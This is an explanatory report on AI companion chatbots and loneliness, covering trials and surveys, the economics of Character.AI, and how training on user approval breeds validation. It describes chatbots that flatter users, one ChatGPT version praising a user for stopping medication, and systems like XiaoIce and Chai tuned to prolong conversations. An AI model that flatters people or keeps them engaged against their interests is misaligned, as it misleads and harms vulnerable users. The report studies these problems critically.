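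Later studies of the internet and social media haven't settled the matter either. Some support the social compensation hypothesis, and others support the rich-get-richer hypothesis. The results may depend on what people do online and which outcome researchers measure.

Randomised trials would provide better evidence if they reported results separately for isolated people. Kirk and colleagues found no difference by loneliness in their British trial, but their test was weak.

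Another trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), took the opposite approach and randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group ended up less lonely and saw more people in person, and they were still less lonely two weeks after they had gone back to using AI. Most participants (84.4%) used AI mainly for productivity, so the result suggests that even this kind of use can reduce human contact. Some said they had asked other people for help during the break.

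It is unclear whether isolated people would gain more or less than others from such a break. They have fewer people to ask for help, so giving up ChatGPT might leave them stuck. But asking a neighbour to help with a form could be their only conversation that day. The loneliness result is an average over all participants, who knew they were giving up AI and may have expected to feel better for it. The estimated effect was fairly small (−0.10 at the end of the break, p = .03).

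### Who else might be vulnerable?

In 2024, Auren Liu, Pat Pataranutaporn and Pattie Maes at MIT surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. How much people used chatbots didn't directly predict how lonely they were. A smaller social network, neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood) and problematic chatbot use did predict loneliness.

The MIT researchers also sorted the users into seven profiles using cluster analysis, a method that groups people who give similar answers. Some users seemed to have gained social confidence, while others seemed at risk of withdrawing further, even when they used chatbots for similar amounts of time. This is a good reason not to treat all heavy users alike. But cluster analysis will produce groups from almost any data, and a single survey can't show whether people move between groups as their lives change.

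Attachment style may also matter. In the March 2025 version of the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants with a stronger tendency to become emotionally attached to others were lonelier after a month of using ChatGPT. The researchers called this analysis exploratory, and the lack of a chatbot-free group limits it too.

Little research compares users in different countries. Iina Savolainen of Tampere University, who led a survey of social chatbot users across several cultures, told PsyPost that few studies had examined who uses these tools and how that use relates to wellbeing. Most of the evidence here comes from Britain and the United States, where living alone or depending on relatives may mean something different than in Japan or Italy.

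The gap between vulnerable people and others looks wider among children, at least in chatbot use. In a 2025 British survey by Internet Matters, a nonprofit that advises parents on online safety, 12% of the children who used chatbots said they did so because they had nobody else to talk to, compared with 23% among vulnerable children. The survey defined vulnerable children as those with special educational needs or a health condition that requires professional help, so many of them may have had plenty of friends.

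The Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence, surveyed about 11,000 teenagers in England and Wales in 2025. Around a quarter had used a chatbot for mental health support in the past year, compared with about 40% of those affected by serious violence. Teenagers who have been attacked need more support and may be on a long waiting list for it, so this difference doesn't show that chatbots harm them. They may also have good reasons not to tell an adult what happened, such as fear of the police or their attacker.

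## Is a chatbot better than nothing for someone with nobody else?

For someone with no human contact, a chatbot is probably better than nothing in many cases. But researchers have rarely tested chatbots on people in that position, and many who seem to have nobody do have a neighbour or relative they could call. For them, a chatbot has to be better than whatever human contact they would otherwise have had, which is a harder test.

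### The case for artificial company

In *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem* (2025), Paul Bloom, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, points out that there isn't enough money or staff to give every lonely person a sympathetic listener. He is thinking of people who have outlived their friends, or whose lives are limited by blindness, incontinence or dementia. In an interview with Nautilus, *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), he imagined an 80-year-old with dementia whom nobody visits because talking with them is so hard. A chatbot would keep talking to them for hours, however often they repeated themselves.

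Bloom had already defended artificial empathy in a 2024 paper with Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron and Jason D'Cruz, "In Praise of Empathic AI". They argued that people find empathy tiring and tend to save it for those who resemble them, while software can express sympathy to anyone at any hour. That could matter to people who expect contempt, such as a man just out of prison. The argument depends only on the software's words doing people some good, whether or not the software feels anything.

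Some evidence suggests that chatbots can write replies that sound empathic. In one study, health professionals compared doctors' answers to nearly 200 medical questions on Reddit with ChatGPT's, without knowing which were which, and rated ChatGPT's as empathic about ten times as often. The cognitive scientist Molly Crockett calls such contests rigged because they require people to behave like bots, whereas a frightened patient wants care from people in their own life. Bloom agrees, but replies that not everyone has such people.

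Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder, makes a similar case for disabled users who need a connection, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*. Kuyda has a product to sell, but some users say much the same. Bloom quotes a Reddit user who opened ChatGPT in tears "because I had no one to talk to about it".

### Compared with what?

Suppose an evening alone is worth 2 points out of 10 to someone, an evening with a chatbot 4 and an evening with a friend 8 (the numbers are invented). If they never see anybody, the chatbot adds 2 points every evening. But if they would otherwise see a friend one evening in three, their average without the chatbot is already 4, so a chatbot that kept them in every night would add nothing. If they would otherwise see friends more often, it would leave them worse off.

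The answer depends on what would have happened without the chatbot. A chatbot could help a housebound widow but harm a shy student who enjoys it just as much, if he sees his friends less because of it. It would help both of them if he went on seeing his friends as often as before.

### Thirty students who said Replika saved them

In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 adult students who used Replika in late 2021. Without being prompted, thirty of them (3%) wrote that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One said that on at least one occasion it had "almost certainly" been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life".

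Thirty such accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but they can't show how often Replika prevents suicide. Maples and colleagues emailed Replika users from a list and accepted only those who had used the app for over a month, so people who had found it useless or upsetting had mostly left. The study also couldn't include students who had died. The parents of a Californian teenager have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide, but a single case can't show how often that happens either.

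Replika's design at the time may also have mattered. Clinical psychologists had written scripts for it, and it immediately gave crisis line details to users who mentioned suicidal thoughts, so some of the benefit may have come from human help. Other chatbots may do worse. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a test of 29 commercially available chatbots in which none responded adequately to a crisis.

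These students were lonely, but most of them had other people in their lives. On a standard scale, 90% counted as lonely, compared with 53% of American students in earlier research, and 43% were severely or very severely lonely. Yet 90% reported medium or high social support, and the thirty had about as much support as the rest. The survey is therefore better evidence about people who feel unable to confide in those around them than about people who have nobody.

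Maples and colleagues also asked how Replika had affected students' human relationships. Among the 976 students outside the group of thirty, 23% said it stimulated those relationships and 8% said it displaced them. Among the thirty, the figures were 37% and 13%. The ratio is encouraging, but 69% of the larger group reported neither effect, and people may not notice that they have been calling their friends less.

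### Older people who live alone

Older people living alone come closer to having nobody else. Since 2022, New York State's Office for the Aging has given them ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot that starts conversations itself. The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024) describes Dorothy Elicati, an 84-year-old widow who calls the robot Sweetie and said she might have "lost her mind" without it.

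According to The Star, the agency found that 95% of users called ElliQ helpful in reducing loneliness and improving wellbeing. This is the programme's best-known statistic, and many people have misunderstood it. The Altamont Enterprise's *State lauds use of ‘empathetic’ robots in care of elderly* reported that ElliQ had "reduced loneliness by 95 percent", and Small (2026), in *‘She Makes Me Laugh’*, was still repeating that claim in February 2026. Someone who felt slightly better would count towards the 95% as much as someone whose life had changed.

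The agency that reported this result also distributed the robots. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) reports that the result came from 107 users. One of the paper's co-authors is Dor Skuler, chief executive of Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ. In a separate survey of users in several programmes, 80% said they felt less lonely when the robot was with them, and 56% said it helped them connect with other people. But only 173 of the 278 people approached responded, and they used the robot more than those who didn't respond.

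Neither survey had a comparison group. Broadbent and colleagues also had ElliQ itself ask users the questions about loneliness, and some users might hesitate to tell a robot it hasn't helped when it calls them Peanut. Broadbent's team calls for randomised trials.

A Japanese trial did compare a robot with nothing. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, recruited lonely people who lived alone and were 82 on average, and randomly gave half of them a small robot for four weeks. Among the 68 who finished, loneliness fell by 3.1 points more in the robot group, on a scale from 20 to 80. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed that a meaningful difference would be 7 points, more than twice what they found. Contact with friends and relatives didn't change significantly.

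However, the robot spoke replies written by human operators, not AI. The operators worked in shifts to read and answer each person's messages. Relatives could also send messages through the robot. The trial suggests that a few kind messages a day from strangers can ease loneliness a little, and that people can supply them at all hours.

Trials of machines that can converse are less conclusive. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) pooled randomised trials, mostly of robots, and found a small reduction in symptoms of depression. Only three of the trials measured loneliness. Their combined estimate was a fall of 0.67 standard deviations, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23, so the result is compatible with anything from a huge benefit to serious harm.

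The newest study suggests that people with few contacts benefit most from chatbots. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, 168 of whom had used AI for company or emotional support in the past three months. It measured loneliness on a scale from 3 to 9 and social networks with the Lubben scale. Among people with social networks at the 25th percentile of the sample, users were 1.6 points less lonely than non-users. At the 75th percentile, the difference was 0.7 points.

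This fits the social compensation hypothesis better than the Character.AI survey's finding of no clear difference by network size. But Chen and colleagues surveyed people only once. Older people with few contacts who take up a chatbot may be more curious or cheerful than those who don't, and people it failed to comfort may have stopped using it. Among users, each extra point on a five-point scale of emotional dependence was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness, but dependence could increase loneliness or loneliness could increase dependence.

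### Does loneliness need to hurt?

Bloom sympathizes with lonely people, but he worries that if loneliness stopped hurting, they might settle into isolation. Like Cacioppo and Hawkley, he sees loneliness as a useful signal, one that gets people to text a friend or ask themselves why nobody invites them any more.

Bloom makes an exception for people who can't act on the signal, especially those who are very old or cognitively impaired. Their loneliness is only suffering, and he thinks comforting them is humane. The exception could arguably extend to people who have been lonely for years, since they may have stopped responding to the signal.

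The French trial supports Bloom's worry about behaviour but not his explanation. Its participants saw less of other people and felt lonelier, so they apparently still felt the signal but didn't act on it.

Bloom also worries that a chatbot won't contradict people who need contradicting. He cites a user who told a particularly sycophantic version of ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and left their family, whom they blamed for radio signals coming through the walls. ChatGPT congratulated them on their courage. A friend might have objected, but a person with nobody else hears only the chatbot, which in such a case could be worse than nothing.

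In the Nautilus interview, Bloom argues that we should ask whether people become delusional or suicidal more often after talking to a chatbot than after talking to a therapist, their mother or their best friend. That comparison is sensible for people who have someone to talk to, but for someone who doesn't, the chatbot should be compared with being left alone. Being alone may be miserable, but a chatbot can add other harms, such as praising someone for stopping their medication.

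### A private remedy for a public failure

Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, object to companies selling chatbots to lonely people while governments cut mental health care and community services. Loneliness then starts to look like a problem for each customer to solve. The paper adapts the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", an attachment that gets in the way of the happiness it promises. Muldoon and Parke think chatbots give people just enough comfort to cope but deny them the chance to care for someone in return.

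*Cruel companionship* is theoretical and offers no new data on how often this happens. Muldoon and Parke accept that not every user is affected, and they exclude general-purpose chatbots, the kind most people use for company. An obvious objection is that a widow who turns down a robot doesn't get a place at a day centre as a result.

The objection is stronger against governments, because they can choose what to offer the widow. New York was spending about $700,000 a year on ElliQ in 2024 and had handed out roughly 900 robots. That is $15 or more per robot per week, about the cost of an hour's work at the state's minimum wage. A trial could test whether an hour with a visitor would do more good than a week with ElliQ.

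A robot could also reduce the company someone already has. The Altamont Enterprise quotes a 2020 paper on deception in social robotics, which warned that relatives and carers might assume a robot was meeting an older person's needs and visit less. The older person would then lose human contact without choosing to.

### Expecting less of people

Sherry Turkle, an MIT sociologist who watched older people with robotic pets, warned of a more gradual danger in *Alone Together* (2011). People begin by defending a machine as better than nothing, but it can come to seem better than other people because it never disappoints them. Turkle feared that people would then expect less of one another.

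Turkle's concern doesn't seem to apply to some users. Anthony Niemiec, who has an ElliQ, says in WHYY's *To relieve loneliness, AI companion robots move in with seniors* that nothing compares to talking to a person, and that he sometimes wonders why he is talking to "this thing". But participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial who discussed personal topics with ChatGPT for a month became less inclined to take such matters to a human. A month-long trial can't settle Turkle's concern, however, because it is about what whole societies come to accept over decades.

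The concern also applies less to someone who has no one to expect anything from than to the student who could knock on a neighbour's door or the son deciding whether to visit.

### No way to reach people, or a difficult one

For people who cannot reach anyone, the most relevant results compare a chatbot with nothing. De Freitas and colleagues found that people were less lonely after 15 minutes with a chatbot than after sitting alone, but their participants were online workers. The Japanese trial excluded people with physical or cognitive impairments, and Chen and colleagues recruited at health centres and community activities, where housebound people are unlikely to be. Bloom's 80-year-old with dementia would probably not have been included in any of these studies.

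More of the evidence concerns people who could see others but find it hard or just don't do it. It includes the French trial and the trial in which first-year students became less lonely by texting a classmate but not by texting a chatbot. For these people, arranging human contact seems more likely to help than providing a chatbot, though a chatbot might help them rehearse a conversation they dread.

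It can be hard to tell which group someone is in, because a person who says they have nobody may be right or may be too pessimistic. The director of a volunteer organisation near Albany told The Altamont Enterprise about a woman who asked to use her landlord as an emergency contact because she had no one else. Elicati was less alone. When she fell one day, ElliQ phoned her neighbour and then her daughter in another state, Fortune (2023) reports.

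A device can also be useful by helping someone contact other people. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a study that gave Amazon Echo voice assistants to 34 people over 50 who lived alone. Their loneliness fell slightly over three months, and it fell more among those whose Echo could make video calls. One participant, a man with mild cognitive impairment, used his to call a niece he hadn't seen for a long time.

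## How do companies make money from companionship?

Companies earn money from companionship through subscriptions, paid extras and advertising, or use it to keep people in a larger product that makes money in other ways. Critics often say this gives companies a reason to make users dependent. For Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, the incentive was more complicated. The company lost money on people who talked for hours without paying, but heavy users who paid were very profitable, so it had good reason to want people attached enough to subscribe.

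### Why conversation is expensive

Companies pay for computing each time a chatbot replies, whereas a social network can show an old post to one more person for almost nothing. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter, or adjustable number, in the model. A 100-token reply from a model with 70 billion parameters therefore takes about 14 trillion operations. The model also has to process the conversation so far. Companies can store and reuse some of that work, but a companion that draws on months of chat still costs more to run than one that answers isolated questions.

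Each reply costs little to generate, but people who want company send a lot of messages, so the costs add up. Sacra's analyst note *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* reports that Character.AI handled more than a billion queries a day. The company's bankruptcy filings imply that it spent about $7 million a month on computing in 2026, or one cent for more than 40 replies.

### What each way of charging rewards

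A company that charges a flat subscription gains more from users' attachment than from heavy use, because extra messages add to its costs but not to its revenue. Gyms also charge flat fees, and they profit from members who rarely come. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found in 2006 that American gym members on monthly contracts paid over $17 per visit when they could have bought passes at $10 a visit. But someone who rarely opens a companion app will probably cancel unless they would miss the companion. A customer who talks for ten minutes a day and can't bear to lose their companion is therefore worth more than one who talks for three hours and would happily switch to a rival.

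Companies can also charge for extras or limit free messages. Character.AI's $9.99 monthly subscription includes premium features such as voice calls, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. A message limit saves computing power and gives the company a chance to sell an upgrade. But a person who reaches the limit halfway through describing a breakup has to pay just when they most want a reply. Paying per message might, unlike unlimited chat, make people think about how much they use a chatbot.

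According to Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue*, Character.AI lets anyone chat for free and aims to turn its heaviest users into subscribers. Replika relies more on subscriptions, so it has fewer users but earns more from each.

Advertising revenue rises with the time people spend chatting, so a company that sells adverts makes more money from longer conversations if each minute brings in more from adverts than it costs in computing.

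Sacra's *Incumbents Bundle Character Chat* argues that Google, Meta and OpenAI can offer character chat at a loss because it keeps people using their other products. Meta has put AI characters in Instagram and Messenger. Elon Musk's xAI added an animated companion called Ani to its Grok app in July 2025, at first for paying subscribers. Meta can also profit from conversations that contain no adverts, because since December 2025 it has used what people tell its AI to help choose the posts and adverts they see elsewhere, with exceptions for sensitive topics such as health and religion. Someone who tells Meta AI about a hiking trip may see adverts for boots on Instagram.

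### Character.AI's accounts

Private companies rarely publish detailed finances, but bankruptcy forced Character.AI to. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, set them out in a sworn declaration, which Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, describes in detail. The company had about 12 million monthly users and an operating loss of $8–9 million a month. Adding the loss to August's revenue gives the approximate costs:

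| August 2026 | Total | Per monthly user |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $2.8 million | 23 cents |
| Advertising | $2.5 million | 21 cents |
| All revenue | $5.3 million | 44 cents |
| Operating costs | $13.3–14.3 million | $1.11–1.19 |
| Operating loss | $8–9 million | 67–75 cents |

If every subscriber paid the full $9.99, the company had about 280,000 subscribers, or just over 2% of its monthly users. The company also began selling in-app purchases in early 2026. Subscriptions and advertising account for the whole $5.3 million, so these purchases either brought in very little or were counted as one of the two.

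Computing was Character.AI's largest known expense. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), relaying figures that 404 Media took from the declaration, puts computing costs at $13.8 million a month in 2024, $10 million a month in 2025 and a total of $56.1 million for January to August 2026. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) gives the same period for the $56.1 million. Some reports treated it as a single month's spending, but that would be about four times the company's total costs in August. Computing costs over those eight months therefore averaged about $7 million a month, or 58 cents per user, which is more than each user brought in.

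Character.ai publicly blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Families had sued it over the suicides and self-harm of teenagers, and Rijo reports that lawsuits and regulators put off investors. But the more basic problem was that the company's costs exceeded its revenue. It spent another $19.7 million on staff in the first eight months of 2026, or about $2.5 million a month. Computing and staff together cost about $9.5 million a month, while revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. Even without any lawsuits, the company would have been losing more than $4 million a month. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company accepted this.

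The company's audience also seems to have shrunk without becoming much cheaper to serve. 刘 (2026) reports in *一家AI明星公司申请破产*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Adams's predecessor, Karandeep Anand, had given figures of over 20 million monthly users and 75 minutes a day, while Adams gave 12 million users and 120 minutes. Multiplying users by minutes gives 1.5 billion on Anand's figures and 1.44 billion on Adams's, so the number of users fell by about 40% but the total time they spent fell by only 4%. Either casual users left or those who stayed talked for longer.

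That comparison is rough because the two men may have counted differently and some users may not open the app every day. Character.AI also began to restrict open-ended chat for under-18s in October 2025, and Rijo points out that it is unclear from the declaration whether Adams's figures date from before or after the restrictions began.

Heavy use had also been valuable to the company because it impressed investors. When Character.AI raised $150 million in 2023, at a valuation of $1 billion, it announced that its characters had received over two billion messages, half of them in the previous month. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and rehire its founders. At the rate it was earning money from users in August 2026, Character.AI would have needed about 42 years to earn that much from them. A start-up's owners can therefore gain from heavy use even if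 it loses money, as long as investors or a larger company will pay for it.

### Do heavy users lose money?

What a user contributes each month, before salaries and other fixed costs, is roughly

fee + (advertising revenue per hour − computing cost per hour) × hours

If Character.AI's 12 million users averaged two hours a day, each used it for 60 hours a month. On that assumption, computing cost about 1 cent per hour of use and adverts brought in about a third of a cent. The table applies those rates to four kinds of user. It assumes that computing costs rise in proportion to time spent and that subscribers see no adverts, and it leaves out app stores' commission.

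| User | Fee | Adverts | Computing | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, 10 minutes a day | 0 | 2 cents | 5 cents | −3 cents |
| Free, 2 hours a day | 0 | 21 cents | 58 cents | −38 cents |
| Subscriber, 10 minutes a day | $9.99 | 0 | 5 cents | $9.94 |
| Subscriber, 2 hours a day | $9.99 | 0 | 58 cents | $9.41 |

Character.AI lost about 12 times as much money on heavy free users as on light ones, so it had no immediate financial reason to keep someone talking all night if they were never going to pay. But a subscriber who talked for two hours a day brought in enough to cover the losses on 25 free users who talked just as much. On these figures, the company would have covered its computing costs for heavy users if about 4% of them had subscribed.

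The incentive to encourage dependence depends on whether attachment turns free users into paying ones. Sacra's description of Character.AI suggests that it does, and people are probably more willing to pay for a companion they talk to every night than for one they tried twice. But the published figures from the declaration don't show how many heavy users subscribed, so the size of the incentive is unknown.

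Free users were also costing the company less. Character.AI introduced adverts in mid-2025, which brought in about $0.5 million that July, when computing was costing about $10 million a month. By August 2026 advertising revenue had risen fivefold, and computing cost less than three times as much as adverts brought in. Adams wrote that the company had saved money by moving to cheaper chips and adapting "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, instead of building its own. Sacra reports that an improvement in January 2026 halved the cost per token. If advertising revenue had kept rising and computing had kept getting cheaper, a free user who talked all night would eventually have become profitable, and the company would have had a direct reason to keep them talking.

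### Revenue without profit

Some competitors appear to be doing better. Chai AI (2026), which makes the Chai companion app, advertised "$100M ARR" in the headline of a July press release. ARR, or annual recurring revenue, is usually a recent month's subscription income multiplied by 12. Sacra had earlier put Chai's ARR at about $40 million, with over 10 million users, and noted that Chai kept computing costs down by using smaller models.

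The $100 million is Chai's own figure, but it isn't implausible. PYMNTS reports that AI companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023. Chai's figure would be $25 million a quarter, about a sixth of the $150 million.

Chai's revenue doesn't show that it makes a profit, however. Character.AI's annualised revenue rose from about $30 million in July 2025 to $64 million in August 2026, but the company was bankrupt two months later. Chai may be in a much better position because its models are smaller, but outsiders can't tell unless it publishes its costs.

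### How a target for total minutes favours heavy users

The time people spend on an app also matters because companies use it to decide which features to keep. Suppose 5% of a hypothetical app's users spend 120 minutes a day on it and the other 95% spend 10 minutes. For every 100 users, the heavy users spend 5 × 120 = 600 minutes and the light users spend 95 × 10 = 950, so the heavy users account for 600 ÷ 1,550, or 39%, of the total time.

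A company that tries to increase total minutes will therefore give each heavy user 12 times as much weight as each light one. If it tests a more affectionate chatbot, heavy users might stay 20% longer, adding 24 minutes each, while light users find it cloying and leave half a minute sooner. For every 100 users, total time would rise by 120 minutes and fall by 47.5, a net gain of almost 5%. The test would look like a success even though 95% of users used the app less. This could happen without anyone at the company intending to exploit users, or even knowing who the heavy users were.

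If the company counted how many people came back each day instead of how many minutes they spent, heavy users would make up only 5% of its returning users. If it counted subscribers, minutes wouldn't matter, but the measure would favour the people most willing to pay.

Heavy users are not necessarily lonely. Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users with smaller social networks didn't use it more intensively than others, and many people who spend hours on it may just enjoy long fantasy adventures. But in the OpenAI and MIT trial, the people who used ChatGPT most were lonelier at the end, and AI Frontiers reports that the top tenth of users by time spent were almost three times as likely as the bottom tenth to feel distress if ChatGPT was unavailable.

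Even if loneliness and heavy use were strongly linked, many heavy users wouldn't be lonely. If a quarter of all users were lonely and they were twice as likely as the rest to be heavy users, 40% of heavy users would be lonely. Lonely users would still have a disproportionate influence on the product, and a feature designed to keep role-players up late would reach them too.

### What executives say about lonely customers

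Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the market for companionship in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the average American has fewer than three friends and has "demand" for many more, perhaps 15. AI Frontiers quotes him as adding that "people just don't have as much connection as they want". He also said physical connections are better when people can have them.

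His figure looks low. AI Frontiers mentions a 2021 report in which nearly half of Americans said they had three or fewer friends, so more than half had at least four. "Demand" for friends also isn't necessarily demand for chatbots, since a person who wants 15 friends presumably wants people who would help them move house.

Character.AI co-founder Noam Shazeer presented companionship as entertainment. According to 刘, he described entertainment as a $2 trillion industry that essentially consists of imaginary friends who don't know you exist.

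Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, told The Verge that an AI companion should "help you connect with other people in your life", AI Frontiers reports. In a 2024 TED talk, Kuyda warned against designing companions to maximise engagement and proposed aiming for human flourishing. This would be hard for a company that sells subscriptions, because a user who makes friends might cancel. Dating apps have a similar problem, since customers who find a partner no longer need the app. But satisfied customers also recommend products, and Kuyda may believe that people will stay longer with a companion that improves their lives.

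### What OpenAI says it optimises for

OpenAI denies that it tries to hold people's attention. In an August 2025 blog post about what it was optimising ChatGPT for, the company wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do. It also looked at whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, which it regarded as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

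In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a "last resort", but ChatGPT began to show adverts in early 2026. OpenAI promised that adverts wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers, that it wouldn't sell conversations to advertisers, and that it would keep adverts away from sensitive topics such as mental health. It also repeated that it didn't optimise for the time people spend using ChatGPT.

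ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. *ChatGPT Ads passes $1B run rate in 200 days* (Daws, 2026) reports that its annualised revenue reached $1 billion by the start of September. *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. The $3 billion figure may overstate a full year's revenue, because annualised revenue is projected from recent sales and few weeks are as good for advertising as the week of Cyber Monday.

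Most of OpenAI's revenue still comes from sources other than advertising. *OpenAI's Run Rate Is Flat at $50 Billion, WSJ Reports* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that the company's total annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, so the pre-holiday advertising figure was about 4% of the total. Companionship can account for only a small part of that 4%, because few ChatGPT messages are about personal matters and OpenAI's promise about mental health should keep adverts out of some of those conversations. Most advertisers would also rather reach people who are looking for a product, such as someone asking which running shoes to buy.

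Companionship could still help OpenAI sell adverts indirectly. A man who tells ChatGPT about his day every evening is more likely to also ask it about running shoes, and less likely to switch to Gemini. His evening conversations cost OpenAI money and may carry no adverts, but they keep him as a customer, much as character chat does for Meta.

OpenAI's interest in returning users matters more here than its position on time spent chatting. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had set staff a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That goal is compatible with the company's statements, and a person who asks one question a day counts as much toward it as someone who talks for five hours. It gives OpenAI little reason to prolong a conversation, but it makes a chatbot more valuable to the company if people feel they should check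 in every day.

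## How does training for user approval produce validation?

Companies train chatbots partly on signs that people liked earlier replies, and people often like replies that agree with them. Training can turn users' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency for the chatbot to agree. If a model can tell its users apart, it can learn to flatter only those who reward flattery. It is less clear how much of the sycophancy in today's chatbots comes from training on user approval, because models pick up much of it earlier in training.

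### From a click to a reply

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT's models. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good replies, written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, each reply gets a score, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

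People can't score millions of replies by hand, so companies train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgements. In the usual method, people see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. The reward model gives each reply a number, r, and its developers adjust it until the numbers fit people's choices:

chance that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r of A − r of B))

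If people prefer A 60% of the time, A's number should be about 0.4 higher than B's. A reward model can also learn from clicks and visits instead of comparisons, predicting whether a reply will get a thumbs-up or whether the user will come back tomorrow. In each case it learns which replies people favoured, but not whether those replies were good for them.

Suppose a model is equally likely to validate someone or to be candid, and people prefer the validating reply 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Developers usually penalise a model for straying too far from how it wrote before. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of training is

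new odds of validating = old odds × 1.5^(1/β)

With β at 1, the chatbot would validate people 60% of the time, matching their preference. With β at 0.2, the odds would be 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, and it would validate them 88% of the time, even though 40% of people's choices favoured candour. (The 60% and both values of β are invented.)

A company can also leave the chatbot unchanged, have it draft several replies and send only the one the reward model scores highest. If each of four drafts has a 50% chance of being validating, there is a 94% chance that at least one is. A validating draft will then score highest, unless another is better in some other way.

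### Two chatbots built to keep people talking

Years before ChatGPT, Microsoft explicitly designed its chatbot XiaoIce to prolong conversations. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed judging it by "conversation-turns per session", the average number of exchanges before a user stops. They treated conversation as a series of decisions, each meant to increase the expected number of turns, and improved the system by trial and error. They reported that XiaoIce averaged 23 turns per session, more than conversations between humans.

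The team knew that a chatbot could inflate this number by repeatedly asking users what they meant, which prolongs a conversation but annoys people. They therefore averaged the number over one to six months to favour lasting appeal. Even a long average misses people who give up on a chatbot, because they have no more sessions to count, but the team also tracked the number of active users.

Microsoft gave XiaoIce in China the personality of an 18-year-old girl who was always reliable, sympathetic and affectionate. That personality supplied plenty of validation, though neither measure mentions it. In one sample conversation, a man says a woman has just rejected him, and XiaoIce calls him smart, cute and handsome.

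Some people talked to XiaoIce for far longer than was good for them. The longest text conversation in China lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and ran to 7,151 turns. Microsoft limited sessions to 30 minutes to make people take breaks. Zhou and colleagues asked whether a user should stay in control if she was cutting herself off from the world by talking only to XiaoIce. They held that the system could overrule users who were harming themselves.

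Chai Research, the maker of the Chai app, trained a reward model directly on users' behaviour. For *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, which they had trained further on novels. A much smaller reward model scored four possible replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

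In the simplest version, the reward model learned to predict whether the user would send another message. The researchers labelled every reply in a conversation as engaging except the last, because they assumed the last reply had made the user stop. They would therefore have labelled a reply as unengaging if it persuaded a lonely user to stop chatting and call her sister. Another version predicted whether users would press a button to ask for a different reply, and a third combined the two.

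Irvine and colleagues tested all three on new users for 30 days. The figures show the change relative to the same chatbot without a reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best version would have raised that to about 13%. The version that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, so a company that wants people to return every day may build a different chatbot from a company that wants long conversations.

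Chai users' explicit ratings were much less useful than their behaviour. About 84% of the ratings were the maximum four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four-star replies had no clear effect on conversation length. Choosing from 16 replies instead of four lengthened conversations even further but quadrupled the computing cost, so Chai kept to four.

Chai's own researchers wrote the paper, and it contains placeholders where a few results should be. It also didn't measure flattery, so we don't know whether the reward model favoured validating replies, funnier ones or ones with better cliffhangers.

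### Do people reward validation?

Training on approval produces validation only if people approve of being validated. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often chatbots side with their users and how people respond.

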